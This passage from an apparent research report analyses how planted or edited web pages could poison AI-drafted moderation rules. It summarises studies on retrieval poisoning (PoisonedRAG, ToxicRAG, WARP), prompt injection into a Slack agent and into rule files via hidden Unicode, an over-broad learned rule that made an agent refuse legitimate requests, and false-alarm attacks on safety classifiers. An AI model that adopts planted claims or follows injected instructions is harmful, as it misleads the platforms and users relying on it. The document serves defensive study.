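Preferring government pages would remove most content farms, but official documents can also have serious problems with their sources. On 10 April 2026, South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. In a statement carried by the government's news agency (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026), he said the "most plausible explanation" was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them. At least six of the 67 academic references did not exist, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy Because The Research In It Was Fake*. The journals were real, but their editors confirmed to the news site News24 that they had never published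 the articles.

In the United States, false references supported rules that had already cut tens of millions of dollars in grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The Department of Health and Human Services had also set new conditions for the remaining grants. A federal judge, Christopher Cooper, blocked the changes in August 2026 while the case continues. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that, of seven articles the department cited, two appeared to be invented and three were missing from the journals it had named. Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but 24sata's *Nova sramota Kennedyjeva ministarstva* notes that he did not find that the department had used AI.

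The quotations requested in Deep Policy Research partly protect it against this mistake, but not against a page whose own references are false. For 16 days, the South African draft was a current policy document from a national government, so a drafting model would have had good reason to trust it.

Systems that draft security rules from threat reports, such as AutoSigma, face the same problem. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes such reports and has admitted that two from 2025 contained sources invented by AI. Researchers found errors in 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them, according to iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*. Nobody can check a claim by following a wrong footnote, even if the claim itself is true.

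### Standards that no public page contains

Some of the rules a company needs aren't on the web at all. Wu and colleagues give examples of expert rules, including one that forbids pictures of the inside of a human mouth, even close-ups of forced smiles that show teeth. Others forbid sensationalised stories about the Amish, and guns pointed at the audience or the edge of the frame. A search for "offensive advertising" probably wouldn't turn up any of them.

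This kind of failure leaves a gap in the rules or fills it with something general. For offensive advertisements, the system found Wikipedia's article on shock advertising and produced a rule that lists lewd references, obscenity, brutality, nudity, profanity and repulsive images. The list is sensible, but it doesn't help a reader model decide about a close-up of somebody's teeth, and more searching wouldn't help either.

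Reviewers can easily miss the gap too. The three reviewers gave the finance rules the top mark for usefulness to Taboola in 360 of 487 ratings, a larger share than in any other domain. Yet in the advertising test, the drafted rules fell furthest short of the experts' rules in finance. This can happen because a reviewer who reads one drafted rule at a time can judge whether it belongs in the policy but not what else the policy needs. The ratings are also weak evidence because the reviewers agreed with each other 53% of the time, slightly less than the 58% expected by chance.

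### When a guard reads pages while judging a case

A moderation system could search the web as it judges each case instead of using a rule set. An accurate, well-meant page might then do harm just by being on the topic. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested something close to this using their AgentREVEAL framework. They took 320 harmful requests and collected up to five real web pages on the topic of each, 1,405 in all, ranging from pages that argue against the act to pages that help with it. They gave eight open models each request either alone or with an instruction to fetch one of the pages and base the answer on it. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

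The average score was 1.80 without a page and 2.91 with the pages that helped most. With pages that opposed the act, it was 2.25, which is 25% higher than with no page. Qwen2.5-14B refused to write a bomb threat when given only the request, but wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's page about evacuation and reporting incidents. Nawal and colleagues think that such a page makes the subject more prominent and the model then supplies the harmful details from its training. Their other results fit this explanation. Pages on unrelated subjects didn't raise the scores, and masking the topic's keywords in an opposing page restored refusals.

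The 25% increase is in the average score, not the number of harmful answers. It depends heavily on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which made up four of the eight models. With opposing pages, those four models' average score rose by 37%, compared with 12% for the other four. Among closed models, the score rose by less than 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.39 and 0.61 points for two Gemini models.

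*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) found a similar split using Wikipedia articles. Articles on the topic that didn't contain the harmful answer clearly increased unsafe responses from Qwen2.5-7B and slightly increased them from Phi-4. Three other models stayed near or below their usual rate. Both studies included Gemma 3 12B, and neither found a clear increase for it.

An earlier study, *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), tested five models with no retrieval, with Wikipedia and with the open web. On one of two sets of harmful requests, the models refused 84% on average without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia and about 60% with the web. Most of the drop occurred with Wikipedia alone, so low-quality websites can't have been the main cause. Instructions to consider safety raised the refusal rate with web search to between 70% and 75%. Yu and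 colleagues concluded that the effect hardly depends on what the retrieved text contains. This is doubtful, because unrelated pages didn't weaken the models' refusals in either of the two later studies.

All three studies measure whether a model helps with a harmful request, not the quality of a rule. A drafting model that reads a warning about fraud and writes a rule against fraud hasn't complied with anything harmful. The findings are more relevant to a guard that retrieves pages while judging a request, because the page and the suspicious request are then in the same prompt. Even there the evidence is indirect, because a guard gives a verdict and doesn't carry out the request. Nawal and colleagues also found that average compliance across all the pages fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the model fetched the page in an earlier turn, before it received the harmful request. Writing the rules in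 advance puts even more separation between reading the page and receiving the request.

Nawal and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, each harmful request together with its page, and it flagged 86.1% of the pairs. When they replaced each request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page, it flagged only 35.0%. An instruction to extract safety rules is about as neutral, so a classifier screening pages for a drafting model would probably let most such pages through. This may not matter much for drafting, since a model has to read about fraud, weapons and self-harm to write rules against them.

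## How a planted page reaches the drafting model

The bond seller in the earlier example wants the drafted rules to permit the word "guaranteed" wherever a risk notice appears. The attack fails unless four steps all succeed. First, the seller needs somewhere to publish a fake compliance guide, which may be a new website or an existing page that accepts contributions. Security researchers call this write access. Second, one of the drafting model's searches must return the page so that its text reaches the model, which is called exposure. Third, the model must adopt the guide's claim by writing a rule from it. Fourth, that rule must survive when the system scores and merges its rules.

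Researchers have often measured exposure and adoption, but nearly always in systems that answer questions or recommend products. They have much less evidence about the final step, which occurs only in systems that keep what they write.

### Planting documents in a fixed collection

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou et al., 2024), the usual starting point, describes two conditions that a planted text must meet. The system must fetch the text as one of the few documents it retrieves for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and a model that reads the text must give the attacker's chosen answer (the generation condition).

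The researchers planted five texts per question in collections of between 2.7 million and 8.8 million documents. In the largest collection, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attacker's intended result appears in the output) was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the eight models tested. Attacks that met only one condition did worse. The search component retrieved random characters designed to match any question, but they didn't lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. Text designed to control the model's answer failed because the search component didn't retrieve it.

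Even a huge collection offers little protection, because a planted text competes only with documents about the same question. It also tends to match the question more closely than those documents. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that genuine documents usually cover a subject more broadly. The texts in *PoisonedRAG* contained false claims but no instructions, so they were more like the fake compliance guide than the hidden white text.

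More recent attacks need only one document per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a document that presents the false answer as an update. The document gives the accepted answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete and attributes the false answer to several authorities. Two earlier attacks use parts of the same idea. CorruptRAG labels the true answer as outdated, and AuthChain adds a chain of evidence and signs of authority. ToxicRAG succeeded in 61% to 91% of trials, depending on the questions and the model, and did at least as well as the earlier attacks in every comparison.

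These rates come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The collections held 115 to 9,139 genuine passages rather than millions, and none of the four models had more than about 8 billion parameters. The attack succeeded least often, 61% to 63% of the time, in the largest collection, perhaps because more genuine passages competed with the planted one. The questions also differed between collections, which might explain the lower rate instead.

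A false update would work well in an attack on safety rules. Regulators do revise their rules, so it is reasonable for a drafting model to favor a page that describes a change over an older page that doesn't mention it.

Both experiments assumed that the attacker could write to the collection and knew the question in advance. The first assumption is common in this research. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 64 papers on attacks, and in 42 of them the attack begins with content planted before retrieval. Neither assumption fits a drafting model that searches the open web, because its operator has no collection and the model writes its own queries.

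### Editing pages that search agents already read

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an attack called WARP that avoids both assumptions. The attacker adds a few words to pages that the public can edit and that search agents already retrieve. To find these pages, the attacker searches for a topic and notes which forum threads or wiki pages keep coming up.

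To find out how common such pages are, the Cornell Tech researchers put 176 questions to three open-source deep-research agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, dating apps, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a Comcast subscription. User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's, and more than half of it came from Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that it retrieved for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

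Planting text on the live web would have misled real people, so the researchers simulated it. For each agent and topic, they chose the user-generated page that the agent had retrieved most often. A program intercepted the search results and, only when that page appeared, added about 13 words to the page's snippet of about 25 words. The added words promoted something fictitious, such as a restaurant. The researchers repeated this with the three most often retrieved pages, and then with every page in one section of a site, such as a subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject).

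In the table, "exposed" is the share of runs in which the altered text reached the agent. "Cited" is the share of reports that cited an altered page, and "mentioned" is the share that named the fictitious product or business.

| Agent and pages altered | Exposed | Cited | Mentioned | Mentioned, if exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM, one page | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Co-STORM, three pages | 66.1% | 66.1% | 40.9% | 61.9% |
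| Co-STORM, one section | 66.7% | 66.7% | 40.7% | 61.0% |
| STORM, one page | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| STORM, three pages | 87.5% | 64.6% | 45.8% | 52.4% |
| STORM, one section | 90.3% | 72.9% | 51.4% | 56.9% |
| OmniThink, one page | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| OmniThink, three pages | 78.7% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 41.7% |
| OmniThink, one section | 86.4% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

No report named the fictitious product without exposure, so the overall success rate is a simple product:

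Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M | E)

Pr(E) is the probability of exposure, and Pr(M | E) is the probability of a mention given exposure. For Co-STORM with one altered page, multiplying them gives 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or a mention in about three reports out of ten. The abstract describes 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the detailed results it is the share of exposed runs that mention the product.

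Altering more pages increased exposure for all three agents, but not always mentions. When the researchers altered a whole section, OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4% while its mentions fell slightly. OmniThink selects only the passages most similar to the part of the report it is writing, and Zhang and colleagues believe this removes some of the planted text. Co-STORM has no such filter and cited an altered page in every exposed run.

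Results also varied widely by topic. With one altered page, agents were never exposed to it when asked about weight-loss supplements, because hardly any user-generated page came up more than once. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate those search results. For cryptocurrency, agents were often exposed but mentioned the fictitious investment in at most 30% of exposed runs. For alternatives to a roadside assistance company, the mention rate in exposed runs was between 45% and 100%.

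Searches about financial regulation may resemble the weight-loss searches, with mostly official pages in the results. Searches about offensive or exploitative advertising probably don't, since Deep Policy Research found mostly marketing websites for them. Many of these sites don't accept public contributions, but an attacker can easily create a new one. Getting a new site into the search results is harder than adding a comment to a page already in them, and WARP doesn't test it.

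The 13 planted words made up about a third of the altered snippet, but typically no more than 3.1% of all the text the searches returned. The researchers also tested complete Reddit threads, typically 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. These words made up between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. After exposure, Co-STORM still mentioned the product in 52.5% of runs, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. It is unclear whether Deep Policy Research's drafting model reads snippets or longer extracts, but longer extracts would offer limited protection if it behaved like these agents.

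In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues adapted 460 questions from online communities about medical supplements, most of which US regulators haven't approved. They tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that doesn't exist. Only 99 of the reports (21.5%) were exposed, partly because the questions were more varied. Of those 99, 46 mentioned the compound, or 10% of the total.

The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without planting text on the live web, so they counted the agents' citations instead. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the citations in reports from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (3 of 748) in those from OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's agent may read such pages without citing them, so the low figure doesn't prove that it ignores them.

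Some features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search logs, which a real attacker wouldn't have, and gave 80% of the questions to the model that wrote the planted text. They also didn't test how many planted comments moderators would delete. On the other hand, they always put the text at the end, where an agent is most likely to cut it off. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

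The attacker's goal was also easier than changing a rule, because a report on restaurants can include one more restaurant without contradicting anything. Some false rules could be added in the same way, such as an extra exemption for advertisements with a risk notice. Replacing a well-documented prohibition with its opposite would probably be harder, because the model would have to choose between conflicting pages.

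### How often models adopt a bad page

Dong and colleagues supplied a bad page in every trial of their main experiment, so it did not measure how often such pages reach a model. They had a language model write 300 test cases, 60 for each of five kinds of harm, including misinformation, advertising and injected instructions. Each case paired an innocent question with one unreliable page, which they placed after five real search results. They tested 17 models, and another model judged whether each answer contained the intended harm.

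In the simplest set-up, the program searches once for the user's exact question and gives the results to the model. GPT-4.1-mini failed in 90.5% of these trials, the worst result of all. Its failure rate fell to 77.8% when it could run up to three searches of its own, and to 57.4% when it worked as a deep-research agent. The lowest failure rate was 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches. Every model failed in at least 18.4% of trials in the simplest set-up and at least 16.1% in deep research.

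In the deep-research set-up, GPT-4.1-mini passed on misinformation in 77.2% of trials but followed injected instructions in only 9.4%. A drafting model that ignores the hidden white text could therefore still repeat false claims from the fake compliance guide.

Deep research seems to help mainly because it runs more searches. When the researchers made GPT-4.1-mini run nine searches, its failure rate was 36.7% with ordinary searching and 46.2% in deep research. More searches bring in more genuine pages to compare with the bad one. But the researchers inserted the bad page only in the first search's results, so all the later results were genuine. A drafting system could find the planted page, or others like it, in any of its searches.

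Those models date from 2025 or earlier. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten models, most of them newer, on 120 shopping questions. They invented brands, wrote 770 pages promoting them and mixed those pages with 72,039 real ones. The models could search this collection repeatedly and choose which pages to open.

The researchers made three versions of the planted pages, with the same false claims but increasingly convincing evidence. Pages in the first version just state the claim, often in a personal or community post. The second version works it into a normal-looking guide, ranking or review. The third adds ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback that appear to confirm it.

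The table shows how often models recommended a fake brand after exposure to it. The first figure in each cell is for a standard prompt, and the second is for a prompt that warned the model about manipulated pages. The last row averages all ten models.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim in a normal-looking page | Claim with apparent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% / 17.2% | 38.6% / 19.6% | 51.6% / 33.3% |
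| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% / 33.3% | 47.6% / 49.2% | 46.8% / 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% / 10.9% | 32.3% / 24.2% | 35.9% / 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% / 25.0% | 45.2% / 24.6% | 31.7% / 23.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% / 34.4% | 50.0% / 47.6% | 60.9% / 39.1% |
| Average of ten | 43.4% / 28.6% | 48.0% / 36.2% | 51.0% / 38.8% |

The percentages are consistent with about 60 exposed runs per cell for each model, so a difference of a few points may be chance. Newer models still have the problem. With the standard prompt, every model recommended a fake brand in at least a quarter of its exposed runs. The warning helped Kimi K3 a lot but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

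The agents rarely checked what they read. With the standard prompt, they looked for and opened independent evidence about the fake brand in about 2% of exposed runs. The warning raised this to about 17% for all three versions of the pages, yet the models still recommended the brand more often when the pages contained apparent confirmation. Bi and colleagues infer that checking is less likely to change a model's recommendation when the false evidence looks well supported.

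For rule drafting, the false confirmation is the most worrying part. Deep Policy Research is supposed to prefer rules backed by more or better sources, and an attacker can fake both. The rates may not carry over, because a model has no prior knowledge of an invented brand. It has probably read about misleading financial advertising during training, which could make it doubt a false claim about a famous rule. An obscure exemption would be closer to the invented brand, because the model is less likely to have read about it.

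### Many searches and one growing rule set

A drafting system runs many searches for a single rule set, and each of them gives a planted page another chance. Suppose that a page has a 10% chance of appearing in the results of any one search, and that the system runs 15 searches. (Both numbers are invented, as Wu and colleagues don't state how many queries their system writes.) If the searches are independent, the probability that the page appears at least once is:

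1 − (1 − 0.10)^15 = 1 − 0.206 = 0.79

Real searches on one subject aren't independent. If all 15 returned the same pages, the probability would stay at 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and the figure for independent searches. Deep Policy Research aims each new round of queries at topics its rules don't yet cover, so its searches should overlap less than 15 versions of the same question would.

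The drafting model may read a false claim without turning it into a rule. If it adopted the claim in half of its exposures, about as often as Co-STORM mentioned the fictitious product, a 10% chance of exposure per search would mean a 5% chance of a false rule. Over 15 independent searches, the probability of at least one false rule would still be 1 − 0.95^15, or 0.54.

A false rule would then have to pass the system's own checks. Judging by the published prompts, these would do little to stop it, because they don't test accuracy, and a false exemption for advertisements with a risk notice is specific and relevant. Merging would probably put the exemption in the same rule as the prohibition. It would stay there even if no later search returned the planted page, because each round only adds to the existing rules.

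The first round is the most attractive target, because it supplied most of the rules in the harassment test and its queries depend only on the one-sentence definition. Wu and colleagues have released their code, so an attacker who guessed the definition could run the system privately and see which pages it retrieved, much as the WARP attacker does with ordinary searches. The attacker's queries might differ from the organisation's, but the attacker would only need to find pages that kept coming up.

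### Pages that change after someone has checked them

An organisation could check sites and documents in advance and restrict the system to an allowlist of those it accepts. But an allowlist usually identifies sources by address, and the text at an address can change after the check. The pages in the WARP experiment would have passed an earlier inspection, because they contained only ordinary contributions until the attack.

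Deep Policy Research based one of its rules for offensive advertisements on Wikipedia's article on shock advertising, which the public can edit. Other editors may reverse a bad change quickly, but they don't always. Zhang and colleagues point to the "Zhemao hoaxes" on Chinese Wikipedia, in which one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history. The hoaxes went undiscovered for over a decade, until 2022.

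To affect a rule set, a false edit to a web page only has to stay online until the search engine has recorded it and the drafting model has read it. If an editor deletes the false text the next day, the rule drafted from it remains. Anyone who later follows the link to check the rule will find a page that doesn't support it, with no sign of what the model originally read.

Someone else can also take over a whole site by buying its domain name after the owner lets the registration expire. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that this was a practical way to tamper with AI training data. Large image collections are often distributed as lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists had expired and were for sale.

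An allowlist has the same weakness. Suppose a small consultancy publishes an accurate guide to financial advertising, an organisation approves it, and the consultancy closes two years later. The bond seller could buy the domain and republish the guide at the same address with one extra exemption. Other websites would still link to the page, and it might keep some of its search ranking. Large regulators are unlikely to lose their domains, so the risk applies mainly to small firms, temporary projects and personal websites.

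### Manipulation outside the laboratory

Bi and colleagues, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describe a televised consumer investigation from March 2026 in which investigators invented a fitness tracker called "Apollo-9" and published fake expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials for it across the web. Several commercial chatbots then listed the nonexistent tracker among their top choices for a smart health bracelet. This shows that all the steps up to adoption can work on the live web, at least for a product name that no genuine page uses.

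Other people have been trying this for profit. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their study, moderators of subreddits about medical supplements reported that they had already seen posts intended to influence AI answers. The moderators changed their practices in response. Their report doesn't show how many of these attempts succeeded.

Dong and colleagues describe a software developer who lost about $2,500 after code from ChatGPT exposed his private key. ChatGPT had taken the code from a fraudulent GitHub page in its search results.

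All of these cases involve answers to individual users. Advertisers would also have a motive to influence moderation rules, but they would first need to know that a platform drafts its rules from web searches, which few platforms are likely to announce.

### Tests on systems that write or store rules

No published study appears to have planted web pages to attack a system that drafts safety rules from them. In the closest test, *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) attacked SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which protects an AI agent by writing rules after it has observed an attack. One SED model judges whether the agent has done something harmful, and if so, another writes a rule to prevent a repeat.

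In a simulated version of Slack, the workplace messaging service, researchers hid an instruction in content that the agent read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed. SED correctly identified the harm and wrote a rule against it, but the rule was too broad, and the agent began refusing legitimate requests to add or invite people. It completed 18 of 50 such tasks, compared with all 50 when SED hadn't learned from the planted episode.

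More direct attacks on SED failed. When the researchers tried to get their own instructions copied into a rule, the model that wrote the rules summarised the episode and left the instructions out. Attempts to hide a useful rule among many others, or to have related rules combined into an unsafe one, also failed. Forged records of harmful actions didn't fool the judge in any of 10 cases, because it based its verdict on what the agent had actually done.

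Some of this resistance might carry over to drafting from web pages, because a model that rewrites everything as short rules would probably also drop many injected instructions. But SED can compare a claim with a record of the agent's actions, while a drafting model usually has only the claims on the pages. The attack on SED also required the agent to obey the hidden instruction, whereas the fake compliance guide wouldn't require the drafting model to obey anything. Two of the models tested against SED, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, never obeyed the instruction in 16 attempts each.

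An attacker with access to the finished rules could bypass the drafting stage and add false rules directly. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, tested this on a system that directs military drones and robots. The system stores 60 rules and gives the model the three most relevant ones for each command. The researchers added one false rule, written with vocabulary common to many kinds of mission, and it reached the model for 17 of 20 commands. With five false rules, an average of 2.65 of the three rules the model received were false.

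This attacker could write directly to the store and knew how it measured relevance, so they had far more access and knowledge than the bond seller. The researchers also counted an attack as successful whenever a false rule reached the model, even if it didn't change the model's decision. In moderation systems that put the whole rule set in the prompt, a false rule would reach the reader model every time.

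A direct test on web drafting would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could run the released code for Deep Policy Research and intercept its search results, as Zhang and colleagues did with their agents, without changing anything on the live web. They could then add a false exemption to one result and count how often it appeared in the finished rules.

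## What one bad rule does once it is in force

If the drafting model adopts a false claim from a planted page and the organisation puts the rule set into use, the harm depends on how the claim changed the rule and how faithfully the reader model applies the changed rule.

### Three ways to corrupt one rule

The three corruptions below are invented, and each changes only a few words of the rule about "guaranteed".

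The bond seller wants an exception that allows the word wherever a risk notice appears. Any advertiser who adds the notice in small print then gets through, including competitors who know nothing about the attack. The filter misses more harmful advertisements, but the operator sees fewer blocks and probably fewer appeals, which looks like an improvement. The operator may not learn of the problem until investors who have lost money complain.

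A rule with a widened condition could treat any mention of deposit insurance as a misleading claim about risk. It would then block advertisements for insured savings accounts, which compete with the seller's bonds. Because this error blocks harmless content, banks would appeal, and the operator would probably notice it quickly. Widening a rule can also suppress a lawful topic. If an attacker widened a self-harm rule to cover any mention of suicide, the filter would block advertisements for crisis helplines.

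A vague clause might replace the exemption for low-risk products with "unless the claim is reasonable in context". The reader model then has to decide what is reasonable, and nearly identical advertisements may get different verdicts. Both kinds of error become more common, and persistent advertisers benefit. If each version of a harmful advertisement has an independent 40% chance of passing, an advertiser who submits three versions has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6^3) of getting at least one through. The operator might notice only that similar cases have contradictory outcomes.

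The invented counts below apply each version of the rule to the same 1,000 financial advertisements as before, 100 of them harmful.

| Version of the rule | Harmful, blocked | Harmless, blocked | Total blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Exception for risk notices | 24 | 8 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Deposit insurance added | 60 | 80 | 140 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
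| Vague exemption | 45 | 35 | 80 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

The second row assumes that 60% of the advertisements the correct rule would block, harmful or not, carry a risk notice. Precision therefore stays at 0.75 while recall falls sharply, and a platform that measured only precision would see no change. With the vague exemption, the total number of blocks stays the same, but many verdicts change.

### Security filters that learned from their attackers

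Network security researchers faced a similar problem about twenty years ago. Worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer over a network, could spread faster than analysts could write rules against them. Researchers therefore built automatic signature generators. These programs compare suspicious traffic with normal traffic and write a signature, typically a set of byte strings, which a firewall uses to block the worm. But the worm's author also writes much of the traffic that the generator learns from.

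Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, their own signature generator, in *Paragraph* (2006). One of Polygraph's methods builds a signature from every string that all the worm samples share, and blocks only messages that contain all of those strings. An attacker can add meaningless strings to the worm, wait for Polygraph to include them in the signature, and then leave one out. The worm still works but no longer matches the signature. Like the exception for risk notices, this attack lets harmful items through. All the samples were real worms with correct labels, so more careful labelling wouldn't have helped.

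In a simpler version of the attack, each copy of the worm contains each of α meaningless strings with probability p. After s samples, about α × p^s of the strings have appeared in every sample and are therefore in the signature. A new copy is caught only if it contains all of them, so the expected share of worms that escape is:

F(s) = 1 − p^(α × p^s)

With 400 strings, a probability of 0.995 and 100 samples, the signature contains about 242 meaningless strings, so Polygraph would still miss 70% of the worms (1 − 0.995^242 ≈ 0.70). Hamsa, a newer generator that stops adding strings once a signature causes few enough false alarms, missed only 5% under the same conditions.

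Newsome and colleagues also modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers. Without meaningless strings, Polygraph stopped the worm after it had infected 4,990 of them, or 0.5%. The strings raised this to as many as 330,000, or 33%, even though the researchers assumed that every new signature reached all the computers instantly.

*Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, 2006) describes an attack in which a worm sends fake messages alongside its real ones. The designers of Polygraph, a signature generator, had reported that it could cope when 80% of the suspicious traffic was ordinary noise. When the noise was carefully designed, 50% was enough to mislead it, which is one fake message for each real one.

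Another of Polygraph's methods gives each suspicious string a score, adds up the scores of the strings in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Perdisci and colleagues filled their fakes with overlapping fragments of text from normal traffic, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", which appeared in 12.2% of the requests they sampled. A legitimate request with the full text scored points for many fragments and could outscore a real worm. In one test, at the highest threshold that still caught the worms, the signature also flagged 11.74% of normal requests. At any higher threshold, it missed every worm.

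The researchers fooled all three of Polygraph's methods at once in 20% to 44% of runs with one fake message per worm, and in 62% to 85% with two. They wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original wasn't publicly available. If the result carries over to rule drafting, a system that copes well with many careless marketing blogs could still fail against far fewer pages designed to mislead it.

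Newsome and colleagues found that an attacker could cause similar false alarms without fake messages, by adding strings from one kind of legitimate request to the worm itself. By choosing the strings, the attacker controls whose requests the filter blocks. The researchers suggest that a spammer could likewise add phrases from job offers to spam, so that a spam filter would start to block real offers.

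### Attacks designed to block legitimate traffic

The attacks on Polygraph were mainly meant to help a worm spread. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes attackers who need no worm because they want the defence itself to do the damage. They send traffic that makes the generator write a signature matching legitimate requests, and the firewall then blocks those requests. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a service unavailable to its users. It corresponds to the widened condition that blocks insured savings accounts.

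The planted traffic must look suspicious enough for the generator to learn from it, and must produce the signature the attacker wants. Autograph, the system that Chung and Mok attacked, treats a computer as suspicious if it tries to contact too many unused addresses. An attacker could do this on purpose and then send ordinary requests for the page they want blocked. Chung and Mok also analysed the algorithms of eight other generators. They found that an attacker could be very selective, for example by blocking particular pages on a website and leaving the rest available.

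Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, presented two attacks that a defender cannot stop by checking each new signature against a stored collection of normal traffic. A year earlier, they had objected that this defence could take too much memory and time, and that the checks in existing systems were designed for accidental mistakes. Their 2007 analysis and experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa showed that the attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to CNN.com, Amazon.com and Google.com, depending on the case.

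Better algorithms can only partly solve the problem. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (2008), Venkataraman, Blum and Song studied signature generators such as Polygraph and Hamsa, which extract patterns from samples. They derived lower bounds on how long any such algorithm takes to reach a correct signature while an attacker tries to mislead it.

### Where the comparison with language models fails

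A signature generator finds patterns in bytes without interpreting them, so it can't judge whether "Firefox/0.10.1" belongs in a worm signature. A drafting model can recognise some false financial claims as implausible, so an attacker has to make such claims convincing rather than just repeat a string. This is only a partial defence, since the search agents in the earlier experiments often accepted claims about products that didn't exist.

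The attacker also supplies less of the evidence to a drafting model. Most of the pages the model reads come from other people, whereas all worm samples come from the attacker by definition. On the other hand, a signature generator usually needs several samples, while Deep Policy Research can extract a rule from a single passage. The mathematical limits on signature generators don't apply to Deep Policy Research, because it doesn't learn by extracting patterns that samples share.

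Defenders against worms could test a claim about an attack. Newsome and colleagues recommended running the vulnerable software and observing which parts of a message let the attacker in. This would expose the meaningless strings, because they have no effect on the software. A moderation team can't run an advertisement to find out whether it is misleading, but people can read a moderation rule much more easily than a list of byte strings.

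The byte strings in a signature also either match a message or don't, but a model has to interpret a moderation rule before the rule has any effect, so that effect can be weaker or stronger than the attacker intended.

### False alarms in language model safeguards

In 2024, Qingzhao Zhang, Ziyang Xiong and Z. Morley Mao applied denial of service through false alarms to chatbot safeguards. With full access to a safeguard model, they searched for short, harmless-looking strings that would make it reject any request containing them. Strings of about 30 characters caused Llama Guard 3 to reject over 97% of requests. The string has to be in every request, so the attacker must first tamper with something like the template that a user's software adds to each prompt.

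A bad rule removes that requirement, because the moderation system shows the rule to the reader model every time. The attack on the rule-writing defence SED, described earlier, came closer to this, because one planted episode was enough to produce an overly broad rule.

### Instructions hidden in shared rule files

Coding assistants also read rules from files. Developers use these files to specify which style or tools an assistant should use, and often copy them from public collections. In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security reported that it had hidden instructions in such files using Unicode characters that a model can read but a person can't see. The assistants Cursor and GitHub Copilot followed the instructions and added malicious code to a program. According to Pillar, both companies responded that users are responsible for reviewing the assistant's suggestions. In May 2025,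 GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text.

The attack can work even when every visible rule is correct, because the hidden text gives the model a different instruction. A drafting model that writes rules in its own words would probably leave out the hidden characters, but an exact supporting quotation could preserve them. They would then reach the reader model if the organisation included quotations in the rule set. A moderation team that copied a ready-made policy from a public collection would take the same risk as the developers.

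### How faithfully the reader model applies a bad rule

A false exemption helps the bond seller only if the reader model applies it. *SafePyramid* is the best evidence of how reliably models apply the rules in their prompts. Even GPT-5.5 listed exactly the violated rules in only about half of cases when each rule stood alone, and in fewer when some rules modified others. In a third version, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies with invented concepts that the models couldn't know from training, and GPT-5.5's score fell to 12.9%.

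These scores make GPT-5.5 look less obedient than it is, because a mistake on any one rule counts as a failure. The policies contained 16.1 rules on average when the rules were independent and 28.7 when they interacted. Based on the published error rates, GPT-5.5 misjudged only about 4% of individual rules in both versions. About half of the independent rules were distractors, which caused few mistakes, so the error rate was probably nearer 7% for the independent rules that a conversation tested. A capable reader model would therefore carry out most bad rules most of the time.

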